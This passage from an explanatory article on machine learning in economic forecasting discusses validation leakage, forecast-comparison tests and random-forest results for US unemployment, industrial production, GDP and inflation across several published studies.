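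1. Keep only the data published by the forecast origin.
2. Fit each candidate setting on one part of these data and score it on another.
3. Refit the model on the whole window with the setting that scored best.
4. Make the forecast and store it.
5. Move to the next origin and start again.

Nested validation avoids tuning with hindsight. An inner loop chooses the settings, and an outer loop judges the forecasts on later outcomes. A badly designed inner loop may choose poor settings, but it can't inflate the final score, because the researcher fixes every setting before the outcome is known.

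The most common method for step 2 is K-fold validation, which usually shuffles the observations into K groups, fits the model on all but one group, and scores it on the group left out. It repeats this until each group has been left out once, so every observation helps to judge the settings. With five groups, each fit uses 80 percent of the window.

Shuffling months into groups can leak answers into the training data, because neighboring observations can be almost identical. If the outcome is whether a recession occurs within the next 12 months, the outcomes for two successive months share 11 of their 12 months, and most predictors have hardly changed. With five shuffled groups, the chance that at least one of a month's two neighbors is in the training data is 1 − (1/5)² = 96 percent. A flexible model can then copy the neighbor's outcome. As Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out, K-fold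 validation is valid only if a model's errors are not correlated over time.

Forests also have a built-in check that needs no separate validation data. Each tree's resample leaves out about 37 percent of the observations, so the researcher can predict each observation using only the trees that did not train on it. But most of those trees trained on at least one of its neighbors in time, so the check has the same weakness as shuffled K-fold.

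Time-ordered validation avoids this by fitting the model on the earlier part of the window and scoring it on the later part. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used the last 25 percent of the window for scoring. For the six-quarter forecast of 2009Q1, the full window would run from 1970Q2 to 2007Q2, or 149 quarters, and the validation period would start in 1998Q2. Those nine years contain only one mild recession, so just before a severe slump, the procedure would have favored settings suited to calm times. K-fold validation would also have scored the model on the deep recessions of the 1970s and 1980s.

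The training gap also applies inside the window. To imitate a real forecast six quarters ahead, the first validation forecast, for 1998Q2, can use growth data only through 1996Q3. One compromise that still uses the whole history is to divide the window into unbroken blocks of several years, hold out one block at a time, and drop the quarters on either side of it from the training data.

### A ranking that reversed

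The choice of scheme can decide which method appears best. In *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*, Federal Reserve Board researchers Puglia and Tucker (2020) compared five machine learning methods with probit, the traditional regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They predicted whether the US would be in recession at any time in the next 12 months. They used 558 months of data, from January 1972 to June 2019, and tried 106 combinations of up to nine predictors, including the slope of the yield curve, share prices and an index of leading indicators.

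They scored every method in two ways. The first was shuffled five-fold validation over the whole sample. The second was a nested scheme in which they trained the models on the first three business cycles and tested them on the fourth, then trained on the first four and tested on the fifth, and so on through the seventh. Each score is the percentage of months that a method classified correctly, averaged over the 106 combinations.

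| Method | Shuffled five-fold | Nested, by business cycle | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosting) | 92.8 | 86.5 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 92.6 | 85.4 | 7.2 |
| XGBoost (boosting) | 92.5 | 86.3 | 6.2 |
| Support-vector machine | 92.1 | 85.4 | 6.7 |
| Neural network | 92.0 | 86.7 | 5.3 |
| Probit | 91.1 | 87.8 | 3.3 |

*Accuracy in percent, after Puglia and Tucker.*

Probit came last when the data were shuffled and first in the nested test. Every method looked better with shuffled data, but the random forest gained more than twice as much as probit. One would expect this if the flexible methods were partly memorizing neighboring months. Puglia and Tucker attribute the poor performance of machine learning in the nested test to their small, sparse data set. Researchers developed these methods for much larger data sets and often assume that observations are independent, whereas successive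 months of economic data are closely related.

The evidence that probit is better is much weaker. The table below breaks down the nested scores by business cycle. It also shows the accuracy of always forecasting "no recession", which follows from the official recession dates.

| Test cycle | Probit | Random forest | XGBoost | Always "no recession" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1991 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 80 |
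| 1991–2001 | 89.7 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 84 |
| 2001–2009 | 84.1 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 67 |
| 2009–2019 | 97.7 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Average | 87.8 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 83 |

*Accuracy in percent. The first three columns are averages over 106 combinations of predictors, some of them poor.*

On average, the random forest beat the constant forecast only in the cycle that ended with the Great Recession. Probit did so in two of the four cycles. Most of probit's advantage over the random forest comes from 1991–2001, and both boosting methods beat it in the first cycle, although Puglia and Tucker describe its lead as broad.

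Their significance tests do not settle the matter either. They tested eight combinations of predictors, one of each size from one to eight, which they picked after seeing the nested scores. For four of the eight, they found no significant difference between the six methods. With six predictors, the neural network beat all the others. The tests also treat the months as independent, so they overstate the evidence for any difference.

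The nested scheme may also have put the tree methods at a disadvantage. Its inner loop used shuffled three-fold validation, which can favor overly complex trees because they can predict a held-out observation from its neighbors in time. Those trees would then do badly in the next business cycle. Probit has no settings to tune, so the choice of inner validation doesn't affect it.

*Yield Spread Selection in Predicting Recession Probabilities* (2021) reports evidence supporting Puglia and Tucker. It used one machine learning method to improve the choice of yield spread and found the method's performance disappointing, but it cautions against generalizing this result to other methods.

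Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, however, recommend K-fold, which in their tests was usually at least as good as time-ordered validation. They used K-fold only to choose settings and scored the forecasts on later data, so the two results are compatible. Their finding also weakens the objection to Puglia and Tucker's inner loop, because K-fold chose good settings even though some of the targets were average growth rates over the next 12 months, which overlap from one month to the next as much as the recession outcome does. The safest reading is that shuffled validation may be acceptable for choosing settings but not for judging forecasts.

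### Could the difference be luck?

Even an honest test can produce a winner by chance. The usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test. For each quarter, take the gain *d*, the benchmark's squared error minus the model's. The statistic is

DM = average of d / standard error of that average

A value above 1.64 is evidence at the 5 percent level that the model is more accurate. If the researcher set out to test for a difference in either direction, the threshold is 1.96.

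For Nyman and Ormerod's 2020 four-quarter forecasts, the published figures imply a total gain of about 118 over a constant forecast in 83 quarters, or 1.4 per quarter. The standard deviation of the gains was roughly 7. If the quarters are independent, the standard error is 7/√83 = 0.77 and the statistic is about 1.8, which falls between the two thresholds. This test cannot detect leakage, so it cannot show whether the forecasts were possible at the time.

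Quarters are often not independent, especially when the targets overlap. Growth over the next four quarters and the same measure one quarter later have three quarters in common. Diebold and Mariano allow for this by including the covariances between gains at different dates:

variance of the average = (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n

γₖ is the covariance between gains *k* quarters apart, and *n* is the number of forecasts. If quarterly shocks are independent and the forecasts hardly change from one quarter to the next, the correlations for a four-quarter target are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The variance is then 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 times as large, so 105 quarters are only as informative as 26 independent ones. In a short sample, the covariance estimates are also unreliable, and the test tends to find too many differences.

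The Diebold-Mariano test also needs care when one model contains the other as a special case. A forest that makes no splits forecasts the average, and a regression with extra predictors becomes the benchmark if their coefficients are zero. Economists call such models nested, a different use of the word from nested validation. If the extra predictors are useless, the larger model still estimates coefficients for them, and the errors in those estimates make its forecasts worse on average than the benchmark's. This makes it hard for the test to detect a small amount of real information in the extra predictors.

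In 2007, Clark and West proposed an adjustment that adds back the cost of this estimation noise:

adjusted gain = benchmark's squared error − model's squared error + (benchmark's forecast − model's forecast)²

When the benchmark is average growth, the right-hand side simplifies to 2 × (growth − average) × (forecast − average), which has a positive mean whenever forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. The adjusted test shows whether a forecast contains information, but like R-squared, it does not penalize forecasts for swinging too widely. The useless models at the start of this section had a slope of one half, so with enough data they would pass this test despite having no content. A policymaker who plans to use the forecasts as they stand also needs the unadjusted comparison.

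Testing many models also raises the chance that a useless one passes. If 20 unrelated models are useless and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of models, so each must pass at the 0.25 percent level. In the earlier example with 105 quarters, this raises the measured content a model needs to pass from about 19 to about 32 percent.

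That is too strict when the models are similar. White's "reality check" of 2000 instead resamples the historical gains to estimate how well the best of the models would do by luck. The model confidence set, which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used, eliminates models until it finds no significant difference among the rest, and often leaves several. Neither method can correct for versions that the researcher tried but did not report.

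### A protocol for the comparison

A fair test of whether machine learning extends the useful horizon would combine these precautions:

1. Register the predictors, transformations, settings, target, horizons and test period before running the test. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, recommend stating objectives and hypotheses in advance, as psychologists do when they preregister studies. This stops researchers from presenting a chance finding as something they had expected. It can't make them forget that a debt crisis occurred in 2008, so they should also explain why a forecaster at the start of the test would have chosen the same predictors.

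2. Report both a default version and one tuned inside each training window. The report should name the package and its version, and average over enough random draws to make the choice of draw irrelevant. If only the tuned version beats the benchmark, readers should see the range of settings in the search and how often the choice changed.

3. Tune the benchmark just as thoroughly. If the forest can choose among dozens of settings while the autoregression always has four lags, some of the forest's advantage may come from the search. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the lags of their autoregressions with the same validation methods that they used for machine learning.

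4. Use the vintage of the data available at each forecast origin, and state which vintage supplies the outcomes. Chi and colleagues kept their training, validation and test data in time order, but they acknowledge that they left out revisions and differences in publication dates.

5. Train only on outcomes published by the forecast origin, and keep the same gap in the validation step. The code should print the last training date next to each forecast, so that anyone can check it.

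6. Show the results by episode, and compare them with the long-run average as well as with the autoregression. Readers should be able to see how much of the gain is left without the best quarter and without the largest recession.

7. Publish forecasts before the outcomes are known, and keep all of them. Makridakis and colleagues distinguish such live competitions from those in which the organizers conceal data that already exist. A live record rules out hindsight by the researcher, and also by pretrained models that may have seen the test period during training.

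A live record accumulates slowly. With the variability assumed earlier, a model with a true content of 20 percent would need about 90 quarterly forecasts, or more than 22 years, to have an even chance of passing the Diebold-Mariano test. Forecasting several countries would shorten the wait, but not in proportion to their number, because many of them go into recession at the same time.

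## Do the gains for output and unemployment grow with the horizon?

Nyman and Ormerod's tests are too short to show whether the advantage of machine learning grows with the horizon. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues had far more forecasts. They used 46 models to forecast US industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates. The forecasts covered 456 months, from 1980 to 2017, at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. Nonlinear methods helped most at the longer horizons. A later test on quarterly data, which includes GDP, does not show the same pattern.

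### What nonlinearity adds

When a random forest beats an autoregression, the reason may be that it used more data, that the researcher tuned it differently, or that it allows for nonlinear relationships. To separate these effects, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared models that differ in only one respect. They gave each forecast a score:

score = 1 − (squared error / variance of the outcome)

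The average score is an R-squared for the test period. A regression then relates the scores to a marker for the feature of interest, with a separate constant for each combination of variable, horizon and month. Each model is therefore compared only with others that forecast the same outcome. The coefficient is the feature's average contribution to R-squared.

Nonlinearity raised R-squared by up to 23 percentage points. It helped at every horizon for industrial production and the interest rate gap, and in most cases for the other three variables. The average gain across all five variables was about 9 points at horizons of 9 to 24 months and about 6 points over all horizons, which implies a gain of only about 1 point at one and three months.

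Other choices mattered less. Linear methods that discard most of the predictors did up to 20 points worse than the factor model. For the linear models, K-fold validation chose settings about as well as the BIC, a traditional formula that penalizes extra coefficients. Time-ordered validation was about 1.4 points worse. Across all the models tuned by validation, it did worst in recessions.

The published errors also show how nonlinearity affects forecasts of individual variables. The table gives the RMSE of a random forest divided by that of a linear factor model with the same data and K-fold tuning.

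| | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Housing starts | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

*RMSE of a random forest divided by that of a linear factor model, calculated from Goulet Coulombe and colleagues.*

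For unemployment, the forest had no advantage up to three months ahead, but its errors were 14 percent smaller at two years. For industrial production, the advantage appeared at nine months and had mostly disappeared by two years. The large gain for housing starts is partly due to a weak benchmark, since the factor model was 9 percent less accurate than an autoregression at two years.

The gains from extra data and from nonlinearity differed between output and unemployment. The next table also includes kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method that gives more influence to past periods that more closely resemble the present.

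| Method | Unemployment, past values only | Unemployment, 134 series | Industrial production, past values only | Industrial production, 134 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Random forest | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

*RMSE ratio to an autoregression at 12 months, after Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. All methods used K-fold tuning.*

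A forest using only past unemployment was no better than the autoregression, so its gains depended on the other series. For industrial production, the nonlinear methods did about as well with past production alone as with the other series added. When the researchers scored forecasts by absolute instead of squared errors, however, the nonlinear methods kept their advantage with many predictors but not with past values alone. Boosted trees and neural networks produced a similar pattern.

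The gains were larger when uncertainty was high, credit was tight or house prices were weak. Among models that used all the series, the average gain at 9 to 24 months was 13.5 points, and each additional standard deviation of uncertainty raised it by about 35 points. Taken literally, this implies that nonlinear models scored about 21 points lower than linear ones when uncertainty was one standard deviation below average. In the last 20 years of the test, the effect of uncertainty fell to about 10 points and that of financial conditions rose to about 20. A forecaster in the 1980s could not have used this uncertainty index to choose between models, because it was not published until 2015.

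### Is there information about the second year?

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast the average change over the whole period up to the horizon, not the change in its final month. A model could therefore do well at 24 months just by predicting the first year. Such a forecast would be of little use to a central bank whose decisions take one to two years to work.

In their figures, the autoregression's RMSE for unemployment was 1.006 percentage points a year at 12 months and 0.869 at 24 months. The 24-month figure is equivalent to 1.738 points for the total change over two years.

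1. Over the first year, the autoregression's mean squared error was 1.006² = 1.01. The forest's ratio of 0.854 gives 0.74, a gain of 0.27.
2. Over two years, the autoregression's mean squared error was 1.738² = 3.02. The forest's ratio of 0.785 gives 1.86, a gain of 1.16.
3. If the forest had known nothing more than the autoregression about the second year, its two-year gain would also have been about 0.27, or 9 percent of 3.02. The actual gain was 38 percent.

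For industrial production, the same calculation gives a gain of 6 percent from the first year, compared with an actual gain of 21 percent. Most of the forest's advantage at two years therefore seems to come from the second year.

Part of the gain may come from the benchmark, though. The autoregression predicts changes in unemployment from recent changes, so it doesn't directly account for unemployment being unusually high and likely to fall. It is also a direct forecast, and Marcellino and colleagues found that direct autoregressions had 5 to 10 percent more squared error than iterated ones at this horizon. Allowing for that difference would lower the gain to 32–35 percent for unemployment and 13–17 percent for industrial production. These gains are still large, but they don't measure the forecasts' content because they are relative to an autoregression.

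### Why another study found little use for nonlinearity

Chi and colleagues reached a different conclusion with nearly the same data. They used small neural networks to forecast the distribution of next month's change in US unemployment, tuning them on 1980–1999 and testing them on later years. For each network, they calculated a complexity index that runs from zero, where the forecast is constant, to about one, where there is no shrinkage. The table compares their networks with linear versions. The median is a central forecast, and the 95th percentile indicates how sharply unemployment might rise.

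| | Median, network | Median, linear | 95th percentile, network | 95th percentile, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shrinkage (index 0.2) | −6 | −7 | −29 | −28 |
| No shrinkage (index 1.0) | +50 | +13 | +30 | +28 |

*Percentage change in forecast loss relative to a constant forecast, calculated from Chi and colleagues' test results. Negative numbers are improvements.*

The linear model and the nonlinear network were equally good with strong shrinkage. Without it, both were worse than a constant forecast, and the network was much worse than the linear model for the median.

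The horizon is the most likely reason the two studies differ. At one month, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' forest and factor model were also equally accurate for unemployment, so the studies agree where they overlap. The forest was more accurate only at nine months and beyond.

The choice of target explains less of the difference, because both studies forecast changes in unemployment. The benchmark does not explain it either. Chi and colleagues used a constant forecast and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used an autoregression, but both studies' evidence on nonlinearity comes from comparing linear and nonlinear models directly, so the benchmark does not affect it.

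The earlier study is also compatible with the finding that shrinkage is essential. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did not find that forecasters could do without shrinkage. They compared different kinds of it with a factor model, which also limits complexity.

### GDP growth up to four quarters ahead

An earlier study of GDP, *Comparing Out-of-Sample Performance of Machine Learning Methods...* (Chu and Qureshi, 2021), suggests that better data may matter more than a more flexible method. Chu and Qureshi tested forecasts one to four quarters ahead with 224 predictors, with nine strong predictors, and with those nine plus a monthly index of business conditions. With all 224 predictors, random forests did best beyond one quarter. But at the longer horizons, a simple regression using the business conditions index had a lower median RMSE than any machine learning method. The random forest's results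 did vary less between periods.

The evidence is more limited than it looks. Chu and Qureshi calculated each score on a stretch of 100 quarters, moving forward one quarter at a time, which produced 142 scores for the full set. With windows of 64 quarters, each score covers about 37 forecasts and shares all but one of them with the next score. The whole test therefore contains only about five separate runs of 37 forecasts. Each model also had just 45 quarters of training data, which probably put the complex methods at a disadvantage. The business conditions index dates from 2009, so forecasters did not have access to most of its history at the time.

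*LGB+* has the most detailed recent comparison. In it, Goulet Coulombe tested the hybrid of boosting and linear regression described earlier against a range of other methods. He trained the models on quarterly data from 1961 onward, re-estimated them every two years and delayed 37 slowly published series by a quarter. The first test period, 2007Q2–2019Q4, has 51 quarters.

| Target | Quarters ahead | SPF | TabPFN | Kernel ridge | Neural network | Random forest | Boosting | LGB+, alternating | LGB+, competing |
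|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | 2 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| | 4 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| | 2 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| | 4 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
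| Unemployment | 1 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| | 4 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Housing starts | 1 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | 2 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| | 4 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
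| Inflation | 1 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| | 2 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| | 4 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Change in interest rate gap | 1 | – | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| | 2 | – | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| | 4 | – | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.21 |

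*RMSE ratio to an autoregression with four lags, before the pandemic, after Goulet Coulombe. "Alternating" and "competing" are the two variants of LGB+. TabPFN is a model pretrained on artificial tables of data. The neural network for inflation has a special design.*

The forest's gain for GDP disappeared by the four-quarter horizon, while the SPF panel's errors were still 7 percent smaller than the autoregression's. For unemployment, the better variant of LGB+ had errors 33 percent smaller at one quarter but only 13 percent smaller at four. New claims for unemployment benefits were among its useful predictors at the short horizon. For industrial production, no method beat the autoregression by more than 6 percent at four quarters.

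The forest and the SPF were about equally accurate for unemployment at four quarters, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.91. Their Diebold-Mariano statistics were 2.83 and 3.58, above the threshold of 1.64, so both were probably more accurate than the autoregression. For GDP at the same horizon, only the SPF exceeded the threshold, with a statistic of 2.57 compared with 0.16 for the forest.

Even the SPF's advantage for GDP may not reflect any insight into individual quarters. The forecasts of an autoregression trained on data since 1961 revert to the average growth of several decades, and growth was slower after 2007. Suppose it predicts 3 percent every quarter, while actual growth averages 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Its mean squared error is then 2.3² + 1² = 6.29. Always predicting 2 percent gives a mean squared error of 2.3² = 5.29 and an RMSE ratio of √(5.29/6.29) = 0.92.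 The SPF's whole 7 percent advantage could therefore come from knowing that average growth had slowed.

### After the pandemic

The second period in *LGB+* ends in 2025Q1. It has only 13 quarters for GDP, industrial production and unemployment, because Goulet Coulombe left out 2021 to avoid the most extreme effects of the pandemic. The other three variables have 17 quarters.

| Target | Quarters ahead | SPF | TabPFN | Kernel ridge | Neural network | Random forest | Boosting | LGB+, alternating | LGB+, competing |
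|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.40 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| | 2 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| | 4 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.69 | 0.97 |
| | 2 | 0.78 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | 1.32 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
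| Unemployment | 1 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 3.11 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| | 2 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 2.56 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 2.91 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| | 4 | 0.49 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Housing starts | 1 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| | 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| | 4 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
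| Inflation | 1 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| | 2 | 1.29 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Change in interest rate gap | 1 | – | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| | 2 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| | 4 | – | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.95 |

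*RMSE ratio to an autoregression with four lags, after the pandemic, after Goulet Coulombe.*

The forest's GDP errors were 21 percent larger than the autoregression's at two quarters but 35 percent smaller at four. Every other method in the table, including the SPF, improved in the same way relative to the autoregression. It is much more likely that the autoregression did very badly at four quarters than that all the other methods became more accurate. If the autoregression's RMSE doubles, every ratio in the row halves, even if the other forecasts are unchanged.

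The autoregression was vulnerable because it uses the last four quarters of growth. If the test dates refer to outcomes, its four-quarter forecast for 2022Q1 used growth from 2020Q2 to 2021Q1, which includes both the collapse and the rebound. The other scores also suggest that a few very large errors produced most of the gain:

| Score | Random forest | Ridge regression | SPF | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
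| RMSE ratio | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Ratio of average absolute errors | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Diebold-Mariano statistic | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.03 |

*GDP growth four quarters ahead, 2022Q1–2025Q1, after Goulet Coulombe.*

Average absolute errors give extreme misses less weight than RMSE does, and by that measure the forest's advantage shrinks from 35 to 6 percent. The same pattern would arise if the autoregression missed by 2 points in 12 quarters and by 13 points in a thirteenth, while the forest missed by 2.7 points every time. The forest would be less accurate in 12 of the 13 quarters, but its RMSE ratio would be 0.66 and its ratio of average absolute errors would be 0.95.

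Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, did as well as the forest, so nonlinearity can't explain the result either. None of the gains is statistically significant. If the forest kept the same average gain and variability, it would need about 51 quarters, almost 13 years, to reach the 1.64 threshold for significance.

For unemployment four quarters ahead, the ratios were 1.45 for the forest, 0.59 for ridge regression and 0.49 for the SPF. Goulet Coulombe warns that the benchmark autoregression also failed for unemployment and industrial production in this period, so the ratios are useful mainly for ranking the methods. Dividing one ratio by another removes the benchmark and shows that the forest's RMSE was about three times the SPF's and about two and a half times that of ridge regression. Before the pandemic, the forest had matched the SPF at this horizon. Many of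 the models reacted to signs of a recession after the interest rate rises of 2022, while the professional forecasters mostly did not.

### How the studies compare

The next table shows the results for random forests, which most of the studies use. Nyman and Ormerod's ratios are relative to a constant forecast, and the others are relative to an autoregression.

| Study and target | Test period | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
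|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, unemployment | 1980–2017 | 0.93 | 0.90 | – | 0.87 | 0.85 | – | 0.79 |
| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, industrial production | 1980–2017 | 0.95 | 1.02 | – | 0.96 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Goulet Coulombe, unemployment | 2007–2019 | – | 0.86 | 0.95 | – | 0.90 | – | – |
| Goulet Coulombe, industrial production | 2007–2019 | – | 1.01 | 0.99 | – | 1.00 | – | – |
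| Goulet Coulombe, GDP | 2007–2019 | – | 0.93 | 0.93 | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| Goulet Coulombe, unemployment | 2022–2025 | – | 1.43 | 1.89 | – | 1.45 | – | – |
| Goulet Coulombe, industrial production | 2022–2025 | – | 1.06 | 0.95 | – | 1.12 | – | – |
| Goulet Coulombe, GDP | 2022–2025 | – | 1.06 | 1.21 | – | 0.65 | – | – |
| Nyman and Ormerod (2016), GDP | 1990–2016 | – | – | – | 0.94 | – | 0.98 | – |
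| Nyman and Ormerod (2020), GDP | 1990–2010 | – | – | – | – | 0.87 | – | – |

*RMSE ratios of random forests. Nyman and Ormerod's results may include leakage.*

The gains grow steadily only in the first row. Industrial production is the easiest target to compare across studies, and at 12 months the forest's ratio was 0.92 in the longer test but 1.00 in the later one. Different targets may explain part of the gap. The longer test used average growth over the coming year, whereas *LGB+* appears to use growth in a single quarter, as the SPF does. As the earlier AR(1) example showed, a forecaster can predict some of the coming year's growth and still know almost nothing about growth in its last quarter.

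The test periods also differ. The longer one includes five recessions, while the one in *LGB+* includes only one before the pandemic. Since nonlinear methods gained most when uncertainty was high, a period dominated by a long, calm expansion should show smaller gains. Using industrial production instead of GDP is less likely to explain the difference. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues repeated their test with quarterly US data, forecasting average growth in GDP, consumption, investment and income, and the results were consistent with the monthly ones. Nonlinearity helped less in a Canadian version of the monthly test.

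## Do the gains for inflation grow with the horizon?

Studies of growth usually compare new methods with an autoregression. For inflation, economists have struggled most to beat an even simpler benchmark, the forecast that inflation will stay where it is. Random forests and gradient boosting often beat this no-change forecast by more at longer horizons, but it is also weakest at those horizons.

### When no change is a good forecast

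Quarterly GDP growth tends to return to its average within a quarter or two. Inflation fluctuates around an average that itself moves, from high levels in the 1970s to about 2 percent in the 2010s, so the latest figure helps show what is currently normal. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) cites Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), who found that from 1984 to 2000 the no-change forecast was at least as accurate as several versions of the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment.

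How hard the no-change forecast is to beat depends on the horizon and on the measure of inflation. As in the earlier AR(1) example, its mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of inflation, where ρ is the correlation between inflation today and at the target date, so it beats the average only if ρ is above one half. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, by Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports the correlation between successive months for US consumer price inflation from 1990 to 2015. The correlation was 0.42 for inflation over a single month, so the no-change forecast was less accurate than the average even one month ahead. It was 0.93 for inflation over 12 months, and the squared error of the no-change forecast was 15 percent of the average's.

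Most of that persistence arises because successive 12-month rates have 11 months in common. Their correlation would be 11/12, or about 0.92, even if monthly inflation were completely random. Rates a year apart have no months in common. In a period like this one, a no-change forecast of 12-month inflation is therefore hard to beat three months ahead but easy to beat twelve months ahead.

### The case for random forests

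Medeiros and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case for random forests in inflation forecasting. They used 122 monthly series to forecast monthly inflation up to 12 months ahead for the 312 months from 1990 to 2015. They made direct forecasts and shortened the training window as the horizon grew, which kept later outcomes out of the training data. The random forest had the lowest RMSE of any method at nine of 13 horizons, the thirteenth being total inflation over the next 12 months.

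| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| Trend model | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Random forest relative to autoregression | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

*RMSE divided by that of the no-change forecast, after Medeiros and colleagues, with the last row calculated from theirs. The trend model splits inflation into a slow-moving trend and temporary noise.*

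The forest's advantage over the no-change forecast rises from 16 percent at one month to 29 percent at three months, then stays about the same. Its advantage over the autoregression is between 6 and 11 percent at every monthly horizon, with no upward trend.

The published correlations also allow a rough comparison between the forest and a constant forecast equal to the period's average inflation. By the formula above, the RMSE of the constant forecast, divided by that of no change, is 1/√(2(1 − ρ)), or 0.92 one month ahead. The correlations at lags of two to 36 months average about 0.01, so the ratio at those horizons is about 0.71. The forest's ratio was 0.84 at one month and averaged 0.72 from two to twelve months. Its content was therefore roughly 17 percent one month ahead and little or none beyond that. This is a harsh standard, because nobody in 1990 knew how low inflation would be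 over the next 25 years. But it suggests that the forest beat no change at longer horizons mainly by forecasting about the right average.

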